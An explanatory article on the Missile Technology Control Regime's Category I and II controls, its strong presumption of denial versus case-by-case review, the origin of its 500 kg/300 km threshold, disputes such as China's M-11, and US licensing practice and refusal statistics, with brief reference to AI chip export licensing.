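# Presumption of denial and case-by-case review in the Missile Technology Control Regime, and their use in AI export controls

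## What is the MTCR, and how does it divide missile technology into two categories?

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal arrangement of 35 governments that coordinate their export controls on missiles, drones and the technology that goes into them. Seven industrial countries founded it in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles able to carry nuclear weapons. The member governments call themselves partners and work from two documents, a policy text called the Guidelines and a technical list called the Annex. The Annex sorts missile technology into two categories. For Category I, which includes complete long-range missiles with heavy payloads, governments start from a strong presumption that they will refuse an export. For Category II, which ranges from lighter missiles to ball bearings and graphite, they review each request on its merits. US export rules for AI chips use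 similar starting points.

### Export licences and licensing defaults

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad. Governments publish lists of the items that need one. A company that wants to export a listed item applies for a licence. Officials then consider the item, the buyer and the stated use, and approve the application, approve it with conditions, or refuse it. A licence requirement is not a ban, as the MTCR says of its own controls on its website.

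In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of goods with both civil and military uses. BIS's *Denial of license applications*, a section of the export regulations, requires the agency to write to the applicant within five days of deciding to deny a license. The letter must give the legal basis for the decision, the considerations behind it (as far as national security and foreign policy allow), and any changes to the application that would lead BIS to reconsider.

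Officials often start from a default answer, called the licensing default, before they look at the facts of an application. The strictest default in common use is a policy of denial, under which officials refuse an application unless it fits an exception. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the US has a general policy of denial for many goods bound for Russia, but BIS uses case-by-case review for purposes such as flight safety and humanitarian needs.

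Under a presumption of denial, the authority is also expected to refuse, but any applicant may try to persuade it otherwise. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the review standard for one group of exports with possible military end-uses was a single sentence that stated the presumption and gave no test for overcoming it. The MTCR uses a *strong* presumption, which takes compelling reasons to overcome.

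In case-by-case review, officials weigh the application on listed factors without presuming approval or denial. Under a presumption of approval, the authority grants the licence unless it finds a reason not to.

A government can change the default review policy for an item without removing it from the control list. BIS did this in 2026 with Nvidia's H200 AI chip. Exporters still needed a licence, but according to JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, applications to ship the chip to China or Macau could move from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

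### An arrangement and not a treaty

American officials began to worry seriously about missiles in the developing world in the late 1970s. South Korea, Taiwan and Libya carried out prominent missile tests between 1978 and 1980, and India launched a space rocket in 1980, according to CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a think-tank critique of the regime. The Soviet Union was also selling complete Scud missiles to Arab states. Western industry contributed too. In a 1980 report quoted in Bowen's *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (1997), the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency warned that a buyer could acquire American missile technology component by component through normal commercial licensing, ostensibly for civilian purposes.

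In November 1982 the Reagan administration issued a directive, NSDD-70, that made it US policy to hinder the spread of nuclear-capable missiles and to seek common controls with other suppliers. The administration then held talks with the rest of the G7. Rockets that launch satellites use virtually the same technology as ballistic missiles, and by Bowen's account the United States needed some 18 months to persuade all its allies that the controls had to cover both. Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States announced the MTCR on 16 April 1987.

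The MTCR does not cover manned aircraft, although a bomber can deliver a nuclear weapon. An official at the Washington press conference gave two reasons: missiles offered far more speed and surprise, and nobody could see a feasible way to impose comparable controls on an aircraft market that was decades old and worth tens of billions of dollars a year. The regime does cover drones, though the United States has been loosening its treatment of them since 2018.

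The MTCR's FAQ describes the regime as "an informal political understanding" that imposes no legally binding obligations. The regime has no secretariat. The French foreign ministry circulates its papers, and the partner countries meet once a year in a plenary. They make every decision by consensus, including whether to admit a new partner, so one objection can block a change.

The MTCR does not issue export licences. The U.S. Government's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) Annex Handbook* (2017) explains that the partners do not decide on exports as a group, and under the MTCR Guidelines each transfer remains the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government. The regime also has no inspectorate, and a partner with doubts about another's conduct raises them directly with that partner.

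The Annex therefore constrains an exporter only once a government has put it into national law and practice, and even the United States, the regime's main sponsor, was slow to do so. Bowen recounts that in January 1989 a Pentagon official complained of having spent two years trying and failing to get the Commerce Department to control the batch mixers that blend rocket propellant.

Membership grew from seven countries to 22 by January 1993 and to 29 by 1997. India became the 35th partner in 2016. Argentina, Brazil, Russia and South Africa, all once targets of the regime, are now partners. China is not a partner, though it has made pledges to the United States about following the Guidelines. The MTCR's *Membership* page also lists Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia as adherents, which are countries that apply the rules without being partners. The Guidelines do not distinguish between exports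 to partners and exports to non-partners, and the partners have affirmed that membership creates neither a right to receive technology nor a duty to supply it.

### What each category contains

MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) is 82 pages long, while the Guidelines are about two. The Annex has 20 numbered items, three of them empty and reserved for future use. Items 1 and 2 make up Category I, and everything else is Category II.

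| Category | Annex items | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | Complete rockets and unmanned aircraft able to carry at least 500 kg to at least 300 km |
| I | 2 | Major subsystems for them, such as rocket stages, engines, guidance sets and re-entry vehicles |
| II | 3, 4, 6 | Propulsion parts, propellants and their ingredients, composites and structural materials |
| II | 9–14 | Navigation, flight control, avionics, launch support, computers, analogue-to-digital converters |
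| II | 15–18 | Test facilities, simulation, stealth, protection against nuclear effects |
| II | 19, 20 | Other complete systems, chiefly those with a range of 300 km or more, and other subsystems |

"Rockets" in item 1 covers ballistic missiles, space launch vehicles and sounding rockets, which carry scientific instruments. "Unmanned aircraft" covers cruise missiles, target drones and reconnaissance drones. Purpose doesn't affect the classification, so a satellite launcher above the threshold is in Category I, just like a missile built to carry a warhead.

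Both Category I items also cover the software, technical know-how and production facilities for the hardware. The regime's strictest rule applies to production facilities. The Guidelines prohibit their transfer "until further notice", whereas governments may on rare occasions approve other Category I exports. According to CSIS, this is because a country with a missile factory can become a supplier itself.

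The definition of production facilities is narrow, however. They are equipment and software integrated into an installation, and they fall in Category I only if they are "specially designed" for Category I goods. The Annex reserves that phrase for things with no other function, so a machine that can also make other kinds of component does not qualify. This keeps much general industrial equipment out of the prohibition. The original Guidelines did not define "specially designed", and Bowen found that the term was still causing problems ten years later.

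Another rule instead widens Category I. A system that contains a Category I item also counts as Category I, unless the item cannot be separated, removed or duplicated.

Most of Category II consists of goods that ordinary industries also buy, such as maraging steel, filament-winding machines, hydrazine and vibration test rigs. A country that cannot buy a finished missile could use these goods to build one, but most sales of them have nothing to do with missiles. BIS, in the Federal Register (2021), called the review of Category II exports "more flexible". The Guidelines provide for case-by-case consideration of every item in the Annex, and add a strong presumption of denial for Category I.

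Category II includes some complete systems, listed in item 19. For example, a missile that can carry 200 kg to 300 km, but could not carry 500 kg that far, is a Category II item. The partners were originally concerned with nuclear delivery, and in 1992 they extended that concern to chemical and biological weapons. Ozga (1994) pointed out that chemical and biological warheads fit on rockets far below the 500 kg and 300 km threshold. The Guidelines address this by extending the strong presumption of denial to a missile of any size if a government judges that the buyer intends it for weapons of mass destruction.

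### Where the 500 kg and 300 km figures came from

The best account of the threshold is Richard Speier's first-hand history of the negotiations, *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (Speier, 1995). Speier joined the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1982 to start its non-proliferation policy office and spent ten years designing, negotiating and implementing the regime. CSIS reprints his passage on the threshold's numbers, which go back to a meeting on 3 June 1983 of a Defense Department working group that was trying to define a "nuclear-capable missile".

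The payload figure came from a staff member of Z Division, the nuclear non-proliferation unit at Lawrence Livermore Laboratory. This person estimated that the lightest nuclear payload countries of concern were likely to develop in the medium term would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kg. The group cautiously chose 500 kg, near the bottom of that range, because a limit of 800 kg would have let through missiles able to carry the lighter of the expected warheads.

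The group set the minimum range to be controlled by looking at a map of Korea, the most compact theatre to which such missiles seemed likely to spread. A planner there would want to keep launchers well back from the demilitarised zone and still hit targets well beyond it, which required a range of about 300 km.

The group also chose an accuracy figure, a "circular error probable" of 10 km, meaning that half the missiles fired would land within 10 km of the target. A 20-kiloton bomb aimed at a spread-out city would start to do significantly less damage if it missed by roughly that distance. Today's definition of a Category I missile uses only payload and range.

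Other writers explain the 300 km figure differently. Wolfsthal (1994), in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation*, says the founders modelled the parameters on the Soviet Scud-B, the most widely exported ballistic missile in history. Bowen connects the distance mainly with the Middle East. Either consideration may have helped persuade seven governments to accept the figure, but Speier is the better source on its origin. Bowen also gives the Scud-B's range as 280 km. If that is right, the missile would have been an odd model for a 300 km threshold, because the threshold would not have covered it. Vann Van Diepen, who later ran US policy on the MTCR, warns in a foreword that the history reflects Speier's dislike of the State Department, but it is hard to see how that would distort an account of warhead weights and a map.

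The same working group outlined what became the two categories. It proposed banning exports of complete missiles, complete plants for making them, and possibly major subsystems. A country that wanted missiles would then have to assemble them from smaller pieces, which is difficult.

The line is therefore based on a 1983 guess about other countries' bombs and the dimensions of one peninsula. It does not reflect a technical difference between missiles, since one that carries 490 kg is the same kind of machine as one that carries 510 kg.

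### Trading payload for range

A missile flies farther with a lighter warhead because the same engine can drive it faster. A seller could exploit this by advertising a missile with a heavy warhead and a range just under 300 km, knowing that the buyer could fit a lighter warhead. To prevent this, the Annex requires governments to take account of the ability to trade range against payload.

China and the United States disagreed over this in the case of the M-11, a ballistic missile that China developed for export in the 1980s. Wolfsthal gives its reported range as 280 km with an 800 kg payload. China argued that this range put the missile below the 300 km cutoff. The United States replied that the M-11 would fly more than 300 km with its payload cut to 500 kg, and was therefore a Category I missile.

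Rough arithmetic supports the American side. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a ballistic missile's maximum range is about *v*²/*g*, where *v* is its speed at burnout and *g* is the acceleration of gravity. Going from 280 to 300 km therefore takes only about 3.5 per cent more speed. Under the rocket equation, that speed equals the exhaust velocity multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the missile's launch mass to its burnout mass. CSIS's *DF-11*, an entry on the version in Chinese service, gives a launch weight of roughly 3,800 kg. With an exhaust velocity of 2.4 km per second, a plausible value for solid fuel, removing 300 kg of payload adds about 12 per cent to the speed and increases the range to around 350 km.

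That is an idealised estimate, and published figures are lower. The same CSIS entry gives a maximum range of 300 km with a 500 kg payload, exactly at the Category I thresholds. The missile would still be in Category I, because the definition uses "at least" for both numbers.

A missile belongs in Category I if it could carry 500 kg to 300 km, regardless of its advertised payload and range. For example, a missile sold as carrying 350 kg to 400 km would appear to fall in Category II, but it belongs in Category I if it could also carry 500 kg to 300 km. A seller can't avoid this test by limiting how the missile flies, because the Annex defines range as the distance it can travel with full tanks on the trajectory that takes it farthest, disregarding operational restrictions and the reach of data links.

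In August 1993 the United States imposed sanctions on Chinese entities for sending M-11 equipment to Pakistan. It classed the goods as Category II items and barred the entities for two years from new US licences for Annex goods and from related government contracts. CSIS also records a larger transfer of 34 complete missiles in November 1992, which China denied. Under the US interpretation of the threshold, those missiles would have been Category I exports.

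The United States and China settled their argument over how to judge a missile's capability on 4 October 1994. According to the State Department's *Joint U.S.-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994), China accepted the concept of "inherent capability", under which a missile counts if it can generate enough energy to carry 500 kg a distance of 300 km, regardless of its demonstrated or advertised performance. China also promised to stop exporting ground-to-ground missiles of that class once Washington lifted the sanctions. But Wolfsthal noticed that Chinese officials never mentioned the M-11 in their statements or admitted that it belonged to that class.

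## What does a strong presumption of denial demand that case-by-case review does not?

Once officials have determined an item's category, the MTCR Guidelines give them a starting point for deciding on the export. The Guidelines contain four such starting points, even though there are only two categories.

| What the buyer wants | Starting point | Room for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Production facilities for Category I items | Refusal | None "until further notice" |
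| Any other Category I item, whatever its purpose | Strong presumption of denial | Only on "rare occasions", with extra conditions |
| Any Annex item, or any missile at all, if the government judges that the buyer means to use it to deliver weapons of mass destruction | Strong presumption of denial | Some in theory |
| Anything else in the Annex | Case-by-case review | Yes, after officials weigh six factors |

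Three of the four rules date from 1987, by Bowen's account, and the partners added the one about the buyer's intentions in January 1993. Aerospace Corporation (2021) reproduces the 1993 text, whose sentence on the presumption of denial for Category I is the same as today's.

### The four levels

Production facilities are the simplest case because their export is banned, whoever the buyer is and whatever the purpose. Van Diepen's *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy* calls this ban the regime's only absolute "thou shalt not". The United States reaffirmed it in January 2025 while loosening other parts of its missile export policy. The ban applies "until further notice", so the partners could lift it one day.

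The strong presumption applies to all other Category I items "regardless of their purpose". Exporting a large sounding rocket to a weather agency therefore faces the same presumption of denial as exporting a missile to an army. In *A Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty for Missiles?*, Speier attributes this rule to the overlap between civilian and military rocket technology. The MTCR's FAQ calls this presumption "unconditional".

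The presumption about weapons of mass destruction applies only once a government judges, from "all available, persuasive information", that the buyer intends to use the item for such weapons. It then covers even a single gyroscope.

The Guidelines leave some room to approve exports even for nuclear delivery, possibly because of the British nuclear force, which relies on American Trident missiles. CSIS notes that the Guidelines allowed this kind of treaty-based missile cooperation to continue, and a flat ban on such exports would have stopped it.

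Everything else in the Annex gets case-by-case review, but that review is not quite neutral because the Guidelines call for "restraint" in considering all Annex transfers. They call for "particular restraint" in cases under a presumption of denial.

Exporters must also apply for a licence for an item outside the Annex if the authorities tell them it may be for use with a delivery system for weapons of mass destruction. The Guidelines set no default for these applications.

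### What officials weigh and what the recipient must promise

The Guidelines list six factors for judging any application to export an Annex item:

- concerns about the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction
- the capabilities and objectives of the recipient state's missile and space programmes
- the significance of the transfer for the potential development of delivery systems for such weapons
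- the likely end use, including the recipient's assurances about it
- any relevant multilateral agreements
- the risk of the item falling into the hands of terrorists

The original list had five factors, and the partners added terrorism later. The Guidelines do not rank the factors or give them weights.

If an export could contribute to a delivery system for weapons of mass destruction, the recipient's government must also give assurances, even for a Category II item. It promises that the buyer will use the item only for the stated purpose and will not modify or copy it without the exporting government's consent. It also promises not to pass on the item, or any copy or derivative, without that consent.

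According to the MTCR, the partners have agreed that, to support these promises, they should obtain a statement from the end user of what the item is for and where it will be, and an explicit assurance that it will not help to develop or produce such delivery systems. Where possible, and if they think it necessary, they should also secure the right to inspect the item after shipment.

A government that approves a Category I export must obtain binding government-to-government undertakings, not just "appropriate assurances". It must also share responsibility with the buyer by taking "all steps necessary" to ensure that the buyer keeps to the stated end use.

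The United States carries out this duty for drones in several ways. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) describes periodic consultations with recipients of Category I drones about how they use them, and closer monitoring of some military models.

Partners also tell one another about Category I exports in advance. The Guidelines require only that governments exchange relevant information "as necessary and appropriate", but advance notification seems to have grown from a courtesy into an obligation. Ozga (1994), in *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime*, described "occasional courtesy notification" of planned Category I transfers. In *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, Christopher Ford (2020), then an assistant secretary of state, listed "pre-notifying" such transfers among the MTCR commitments that the United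 States would continue to honour.

A notified partner can object to an export but cannot veto it, as the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* points out. Advance notice still means a government must be ready to defend an approval to other governments that may have turned down similar exports.

### What the presumption adds

The phrase "case-by-case review" has two meanings. It can refer to the procedure of examining each application separately, which the Guidelines call for with *all* Annex transfers. Officials also use it as the name of the lighter default, under which they start without an expected answer. They examine Category I applications separately too, but expect to refuse them.

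Because of that expectation, an official who wants to refuse an export can rely on the presumption of denial, and the export's supporters have to overcome it. In case-by-case review, that official would need an argument just as much as a colleague who wants to approve the export.

People on opposite sides of the drone debate describe the presumption of denial in much the same way. The Mitchell Institute (2021), an air-power think tank that wants looser rules, complains that US policy on larger military drones "starts at 'no'". The former director of a Stimson Center task force on drones, who defends the presumption, writes that governments "must work to yes" (Common Dreams, 2020).

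An exporting company can supply specifications and evidence about the customer, but it can't provide a foreign government's binding undertaking or commit its own government to policing the end use. So it needs a sponsor inside its own government, such as a defence ministry that wants the buyer to have the equipment.

The Guidelines do not define how strong a "strong" presumption is. Under Ford's test, overcoming it requires a "compelling reason," and the transfer must be well justified under the six factors. Nearly all of the factors concern dangers, so they cannot provide the compelling reason on their own. If officials find no problem under any of them, case-by-case review should normally lead to approval, because there are no grounds for refusal. Under a strong presumption, officials also need a positive reason for the export.

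The Guidelines list no such reasons, so each government has to supply its own. Ford mentioned several things that would count in a country's favour in US drone decisions, including a mutual defence treaty, joint operations with American forces and a good record with earlier US equipment.

The two defaults probably differ most when the evidence is unclear, as it often is with goods that have civilian uses and buyers who may be hiding something. Unresolved doubt leads to refusal under a presumption of denial, while case-by-case review has no rule for settling it. The call for restraint favours caution, but officials can ask for more information or approve the export with conditions.

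Uncertainty about the buyer's intentions can help an applicant seeking to export a Category II item, because officials need persuasive information before they can apply the presumption of denial tied to weapons of mass destruction. If they have only a vague suspicion, the application stays in case-by-case review, where they may still refuse it but must justify the refusal.

### One request under both defaults

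Suppose a company in a partner country wants to sell four surveillance drones to the coastguard of a friendly country outside the regime. Each drone can carry 600 kg for 2,000 km, which puts it in Category I. The buying country has no known programme for weapons of mass destruction and belongs to the main non-proliferation treaties. Its only rocket programme is a university team that launches small sounding rockets. But six years ago, some military radios the country had imported turned up in a third country, and its government never explained how they got there.

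If these drones were in Category II, officials would work through the six factors and find little to worry them apart from the radios. That episode would count against the buyer, but officials could respond to it with conditions. They could ask where the coastguard will base the drones, obtain its government's promise not to pass them on, and reserve the right to inspect them. They would then probably approve the sale.

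Under the strong presumption, the same facts would probably lead to refusal. The coastguard's peaceful purpose does not lift the presumption, and the favourable findings show only that the sale is fairly safe. Officials would want to know why the coastguard needs such a large aircraft. If a smaller drone could patrol the same waters, the application would probably fail for that reason alone. The radios would also matter more, because the exporting government would take responsibility for equipment in a country that had already lost control of an earlier import.

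The company could still win approval if, for example, the coastguard patrols jointly with the exporting country's navy and only this drone can carry the radar the patrols need. The defence ministry might then support the sale, and the government might find the reason compelling. The government would still have to obtain binding undertakings, plan its checks on the drones and notify the other partners. It would also have to consider how many similar sales it had approved recently, since Category I approvals are supposed to be rare.

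Now suppose officials concluded from intelligence that the buyer's army planned to fit the drones with chemical sprayers. The strong presumption would then apply even if the company offered a much smaller model. If the buyer instead asked for a specially designed assembly line so that it could build the large drones itself, officials would refuse without weighing any of these facts.

### Was the presumption ever a ban?

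Ford wrote the 2020 paper to defend a US decision to treat slower Category I drones as if they were in Category II. Its central argument is that a presumption has to be rebuttable, because one that nothing could overcome would be "just an ordinary rule". Criminal courts presume that a defendant is innocent, but they convict when the evidence is good enough. The United States likewise uses presumptions of denial in its own export controls, including for many exports to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei.

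Ford finds support in the text of the Guidelines. The Guidelines come closest to an outright prohibition when they address production facilities, and they use different language for the rest of Category I. They also leave each decision to the exporting government's "sole and sovereign judgement". Yet partners had not been forthcoming about any cases in which they thought the presumption had been overcome. Ford concludes that most observers and participants had made a "category mistake" by coming to treat the presumption as a simple ban.

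Ford is right about the meaning of the word. According to the MTCR's FAQ, the export of production facilities is the only activity the Guidelines prohibit absolutely. Even the Common Dreams article, which opposed the new drone policy, states that a presumption of denial "is NOT a no".

That agreement makes it doubtful that most observers misread the rule, and Ford's paper does not name anyone who did. Some writers do use the terms loosely. CSIS refers to Category I "prohibitions", although it also explains that governments may permit rare transfers. Ford may have been thinking more about officials' habits than about how they read the text. In *The Case for Reforming the Missile Technology Control Regime*, on the New Paradigms Forum site, Ford calls the presumption "reflexive", and if officials refuse by reflex, the presumption works as a ban even though the text allows exceptions.

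Ford's use of the argument is harder to justify. The United States had determined that the presumption "will be overcome" for a whole class of drones, those with a maximum airspeed below 800 km/h. Courts, by contrast, find the presumption of innocence overcome only for one defendant at a time, on evidence about that defendant, and never in advance for everyone charged with a particular offence.

Ford answers that each drone sale would still get its own review, with no presumption of approval. But that review would also start without a presumption of denial, so the policy replaced the default for these drones rather than rebutting it in particular cases.

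The word "strong" is a further difficulty. Ford argued largely that slow drones pose little danger as nuclear delivery vehicles, but low risk alone is not a compelling reason to export something. Ford also argued that refusing these sales handed the market to less scrupulous suppliers and so harmed non-proliferation. That could be a compelling reason to sell to a particular buyer who has another seller waiting. It is less convincing for every drone under a speed limit, because it depends on who else would sell to each buyer and on what terms.

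The phrase "rare occasions" is even harder to reconcile with the policy because it limits both how often governments can approve exports and what reasons justify approval. The presumption of innocence doesn't require convictions to be rare, so courts can convict many defendants without weakening it. A government that regularly approved Category I drones would have trouble complying with the Guidelines even if it had a good reason each time.

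The Guidelines set no numerical limit on approvals, and governments can exploit this. Van Diepen describes how the Biden administration's January 2025 policy gave officials more freedom to count certain exports to certain countries among the "rare occasions". He warns that other suppliers could claim the same national discretion when they sell to countries friendly to them.

The phrase "regardless of their purpose" is a weaker objection to Ford's argument. It is best read as meaning that a peaceful purpose does not exempt an item from the presumption and is not enough to overcome it. If it were enough, any buyer with a space programme or a coastguard could get round the rule. A stricter reading, under which a peaceful purpose could never help to overcome the presumption, conflicts with the six factors, which include the end use and so must let officials take purpose into account somewhere.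 Ford's policy also relied on speed, which the Guidelines do not mention.

Ford wanted to relax the presumption for only some exports. Cruise missiles and other higher-risk systems would remain "effectively non-exportable except on rare occasions". The United States would "of course" refuse to export any system that officials judged was likely intended to deliver weapons of mass destruction, although the Guidelines use the same words, "strong presumption to deny", for that case. It would also continue to refuse exports of production facilities and production technology for complete Category I drones.

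The argument therefore works for individual exports that a government can justify on their own facts, but not for moving a whole class of items to a more lenient default. But in practice, each government decides for itself what the presumption requires.

### Tiers based on reporting

Control tiers can also differ in what countries must disclose. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists called schedules. The schedules differ largely in how much a country must declare about its activities and when international inspectors may visit.

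Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few uses apart from weapons, such as sarin. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and must declare the facilities that make them and allow inspections there. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used to make inks and mustard gas. Plants that make or use more than one tonne of it a year must declare that they do, and those that reach ten tonnes are subject to inspection. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry produces in bulk, such as phosgene, which is used to make some plastics. Producers must declare output above 30 tonnes a year, and inspectors may visit sites that make more than 200 tonnes.

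The schedules also restrict trade. A member of the convention may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to another member, for the same limited purposes, and must normally give the convention's secretariat 30 days' notice. Members may not sell Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members, except for some dilute products, and need an end-use certificate to sell Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members. But the convention does not presume that a government will refuse to let a company sell thiodiglycol to an ink factory in another member country. The MTCR, by contrast, applies its presumption of denial to exports to partners and non-partners alike.

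The MTCR's founders considered and rejected a treaty with enforcement and verification. Speier explains that they did not want to treat all missiles alike. Air-defence and anti-tank missiles can help a weaker country resist an attack, and many of their components also fit the missiles that the regime was trying to stop. Treaty rules have to be clear enough to enforce, which makes case-by-case distinctions difficult. A treaty that made such distinctions would have needed a powerful body to settle disputes, with intrusive inspections that could themselves expose missile technology. Speier also expected negotiators to demand assurances that the treaty permitted anything it did not prohibit.

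Speier was arguing against proposals to replace the MTCR, so this assessment is not neutral. Inspectors have since made thousands of visits to industrial sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which suggests that a treaty can monitor an industry with many legitimate uses. Missile designs may be harder to protect during an inspection than a chemical plant's trade secrets. Still, the MTCR's choice left a gap, because a partner can refuse to sell a country rocket stages, but the regime does not require that country to declare the ones it builds itself.

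## How are Category II requests reviewed, and how often are they refused?

In the United States, BIS refuses very few applications to export missile technology. According to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*, BIS approved 1,215 applications and denied eight in the year to September 2023. The refusal rate is low partly because many exporters never apply for a licence they expect BIS to refuse.

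### From application to decision

BIS licenses Category II goods such as a batch mixer that blends solid rocket propellant, or an inertial navigation unit, which works out an aircraft's position from its own gyroscopes and accelerometers. The State Department licenses most complete missiles and drones, including those in Category II, according to BIS's *Missile Technology FAQs*.

The review rules are in section 742.5 of the US Export Administration Regulations. Exporters need a licence to send goods on the missile list to any country except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. They therefore need one even for sales to France or Japan, which are MTCR partners.

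Some goods are exempt from this requirement. The FAQs, which BIS last updated before 2013, list several licence exceptions that an airline's supplier might use to send a replacement navigation unit. A propellant mixer is not an aircraft part, so its maker would have to apply for a licence.

The applicant supplies technical specifications and evidence that the end user's business is legitimate. If the item is for a rocket project, the applicant must also state the rocket's maximum range and payload. BIS may return an application without a decision if this information is missing.

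BIS seeks recommendations from the Departments of Defense, Energy and State as appropriate, and one of its own units gathers intelligence on some of the foreign parties. When the departments disagree, the application goes to an interagency Operating Committee and can then go to a committee of assistant secretaries. Of about 38,000 applications for goods of all kinds in fiscal 2023, the Operating Committee reviewed 614 and sent 45 to the higher committee. The average application took 38 days that year. The average had risen to 62 days by 2025, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*.

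### The "material contribution" test

In a case-by-case review, American reviewers have to decide whether the export "would make a material contribution to the proliferation of missiles". If they conclude that it would, section 742.5 requires them to deny the licence. The MTCR Guidelines have no equivalent rule for Category II.

Section 742.5 defines "missiles" by the payload and range thresholds of Category I, so the test for a Category II component is whether it would help someone acquire a Category I system. Because the section does not define "material contribution", officials must judge how much help counts as one.

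Read literally, that leaves out a missile that carries 200 kg for 400 km. A separate "catch-all" rule covers much of the gap. It applies to goods that are not on any missile list if the exporter knows they are for certain missile projects or the government warns the exporter that they may be. According to the FAQs, the rule covers missiles and drones with a range of 300 km or more in a specified group of countries, whatever their payload. In 2002 that group included China, India, Iran, Israel, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The rule also covers systems of any range meant to deliver weapons of mass destruction, except the nuclear forces of NATO members that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers.

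The American review factors largely match the MTCR's six, but they add whether there is an earlier contract and do not mention terrorism. The list is open-ended, so officials can still consider terrorism. Section 742.5 also has a special provision for mixer contracts signed before 19 January 1990. That date suggests that the Commerce Department began controlling the mixers about a year after the Pentagon official complained that it had not acted.

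Suppose the mixer's buyer makes industrial sealants in a country with no rocket programme. Officials could check whether the machine's size suits the factory's output, and if it did, they would have little reason to refuse. Now suppose the buyer is a trading company that will not say where the mixer is going, in a country struggling to make large solid-fuel motors. The same machine might remove a bottleneck in a missile programme, and officials would probably conclude that it would make a material contribution.

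The navigation unit has an advantage because, under section 742.5, officials look favourably on navigation equipment and certain jet engines if they are for manned aircraft, satellites, land vehicles or ships, "in quantities appropriate for replacement". An airline with ten aircraft could expect approval for three spare units, but officials would question an order for sixty.

BIS can also refuse a licence on missile grounds for goods that are not on the missile list. In the FAQs, an exporter asks why BIS cited missile concerns when it denied a licence for a machine tool that is not controlled for missile reasons. BIS answers that it can review any application for all proliferation concerns, and that this sale would have made a material contribution to proliferation.

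### Conditions and destinations

Approval often comes with obligations. According to an archived version of the *Missile Technology FAQs*, the United States needs assurances from the buyer's government before it will license some exports. A hardware licence also normally covers the minimum software and know-how needed to install, run and repair the hardware, but BIS can exclude them through a licence condition. Later software fixes are allowed to correct defects but not to improve performance.

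BIS does most of its checks after goods have shipped. In fiscal 2025, it carried out 1,786 checks after shipment and only 54 before licensing, for goods of all kinds. A check after shipment can reveal that a mixer has disappeared, but only after the buyer has received it.

Review can be stricter than the Category II default for some destinations. For China, officials apply section 742.5 together with a broader national security policy. Under that policy, set out in BIS's regulations, they generally approve civil goods for civil users but presume denial for anything that would contribute materially to weapons systems. The Commerce Secretary must also certify to Congress that an export of missile technology to China will not harm the American space launch industry or measurably improve China's missile or space launch capabilities. Some items for manned aircraft are exempt. According to the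 FAQs, certification can take several months.

Russia is an MTCR partner, yet the United States applies a policy of denial to Russian applications for anything on the missile list, except in support of civil space cooperation. This default, which covers even items such as gyroscopes, is stricter than the one the MTCR sets for complete long-range missiles.

### Approvals, refusals and returns

The figures below come from the 2023 report, BIS's *FY 2022 Annual Report* and the Commerce Department's *Missile Technology Controls* (2006), which covers fiscal 2005 and counts catch-all cases separately. The last column leaves out returned applications.

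| Fiscal year | Approved | Denied | Returned without action | Denials as a share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,215 ($13.1bn) | 8 ($55.7m) | 48 ($27.0m) | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 1,271 ($38.6bn) | 7 ($3.6m) | 46 ($421.2m) | 0.5% |
| 2005, listed items | 793 ($2.1bn) | 5 ($0.6m) | 31 ($48.8m) | 0.6% |
| 2005, catch-all cases | 101 ($13.8m) | 35 ($9.4m) | 176 ($12.9m) | 26% |

The refusal rate for listed items was about the same in 2023 as in 2005. It is also low for other kinds of goods. In fiscal 2023, BIS denied 14 applications for items on its chemical and biological weapons list and approved 4,036.

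The dollar values are less informative. Between 2022 and 2023 the approved value fell by two-thirds while the number of approvals fell by only 4 per cent, which suggests that a few very large applications dominate the total. In 2005, two applications for exports to the United Kingdom made up more than half of the approved value. Approval also does not mean that the goods were shipped. American companies exported $8.5 billion of goods under BIS licences of every kind in fiscal 2023, less than the value of the applications involving missile technology that BIS approved that year.

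Counting returned applications can greatly change the approval rate, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes about BIS data in general. BIS approved 74 per cent of the catch-all cases it decided in 2005, but only 32 per cent if returned cases are counted. A return is not necessarily a refusal. The Commerce Department returned many of those cases because a rule change had removed the licence requirement for some Indian space organisations, or because its review had found no proliferation concern.

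These figures only approximate Category II requests. They leave out the complete systems that the State Department licenses, and they can include manufacturing equipment for Category I items, which Commerce also handles. They classify applications by what the exporter wanted to sell, not by the reason for refusal, so the machine tool in the FAQs would not appear as a missile-technology denial.

Rule changes also affect the count. In January 2026 BIS made some drones on the missile list easier to export to close allies, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (*BIS revises licensing requirements for commercial UAVs*), so fewer of these drones may need individual licences in future.

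More recent figures and figures from other countries are harder to find. BIS's report for 2025 gives a total of about 30,500 applications, but its main text has no separate figure for missile technology. The UK government's *Strategic export controls* (2026) breaks down British licensing decisions for 2025 by country, so they cannot be compared directly with the American missile figures.

### Why refusals are so rare

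The Commerce Department gave two reasons in its 2006 report. Exporters generally do not pursue sales they expect the department to reject, and most applications are for countries that raise no missile concerns, such as other MTCR partners.

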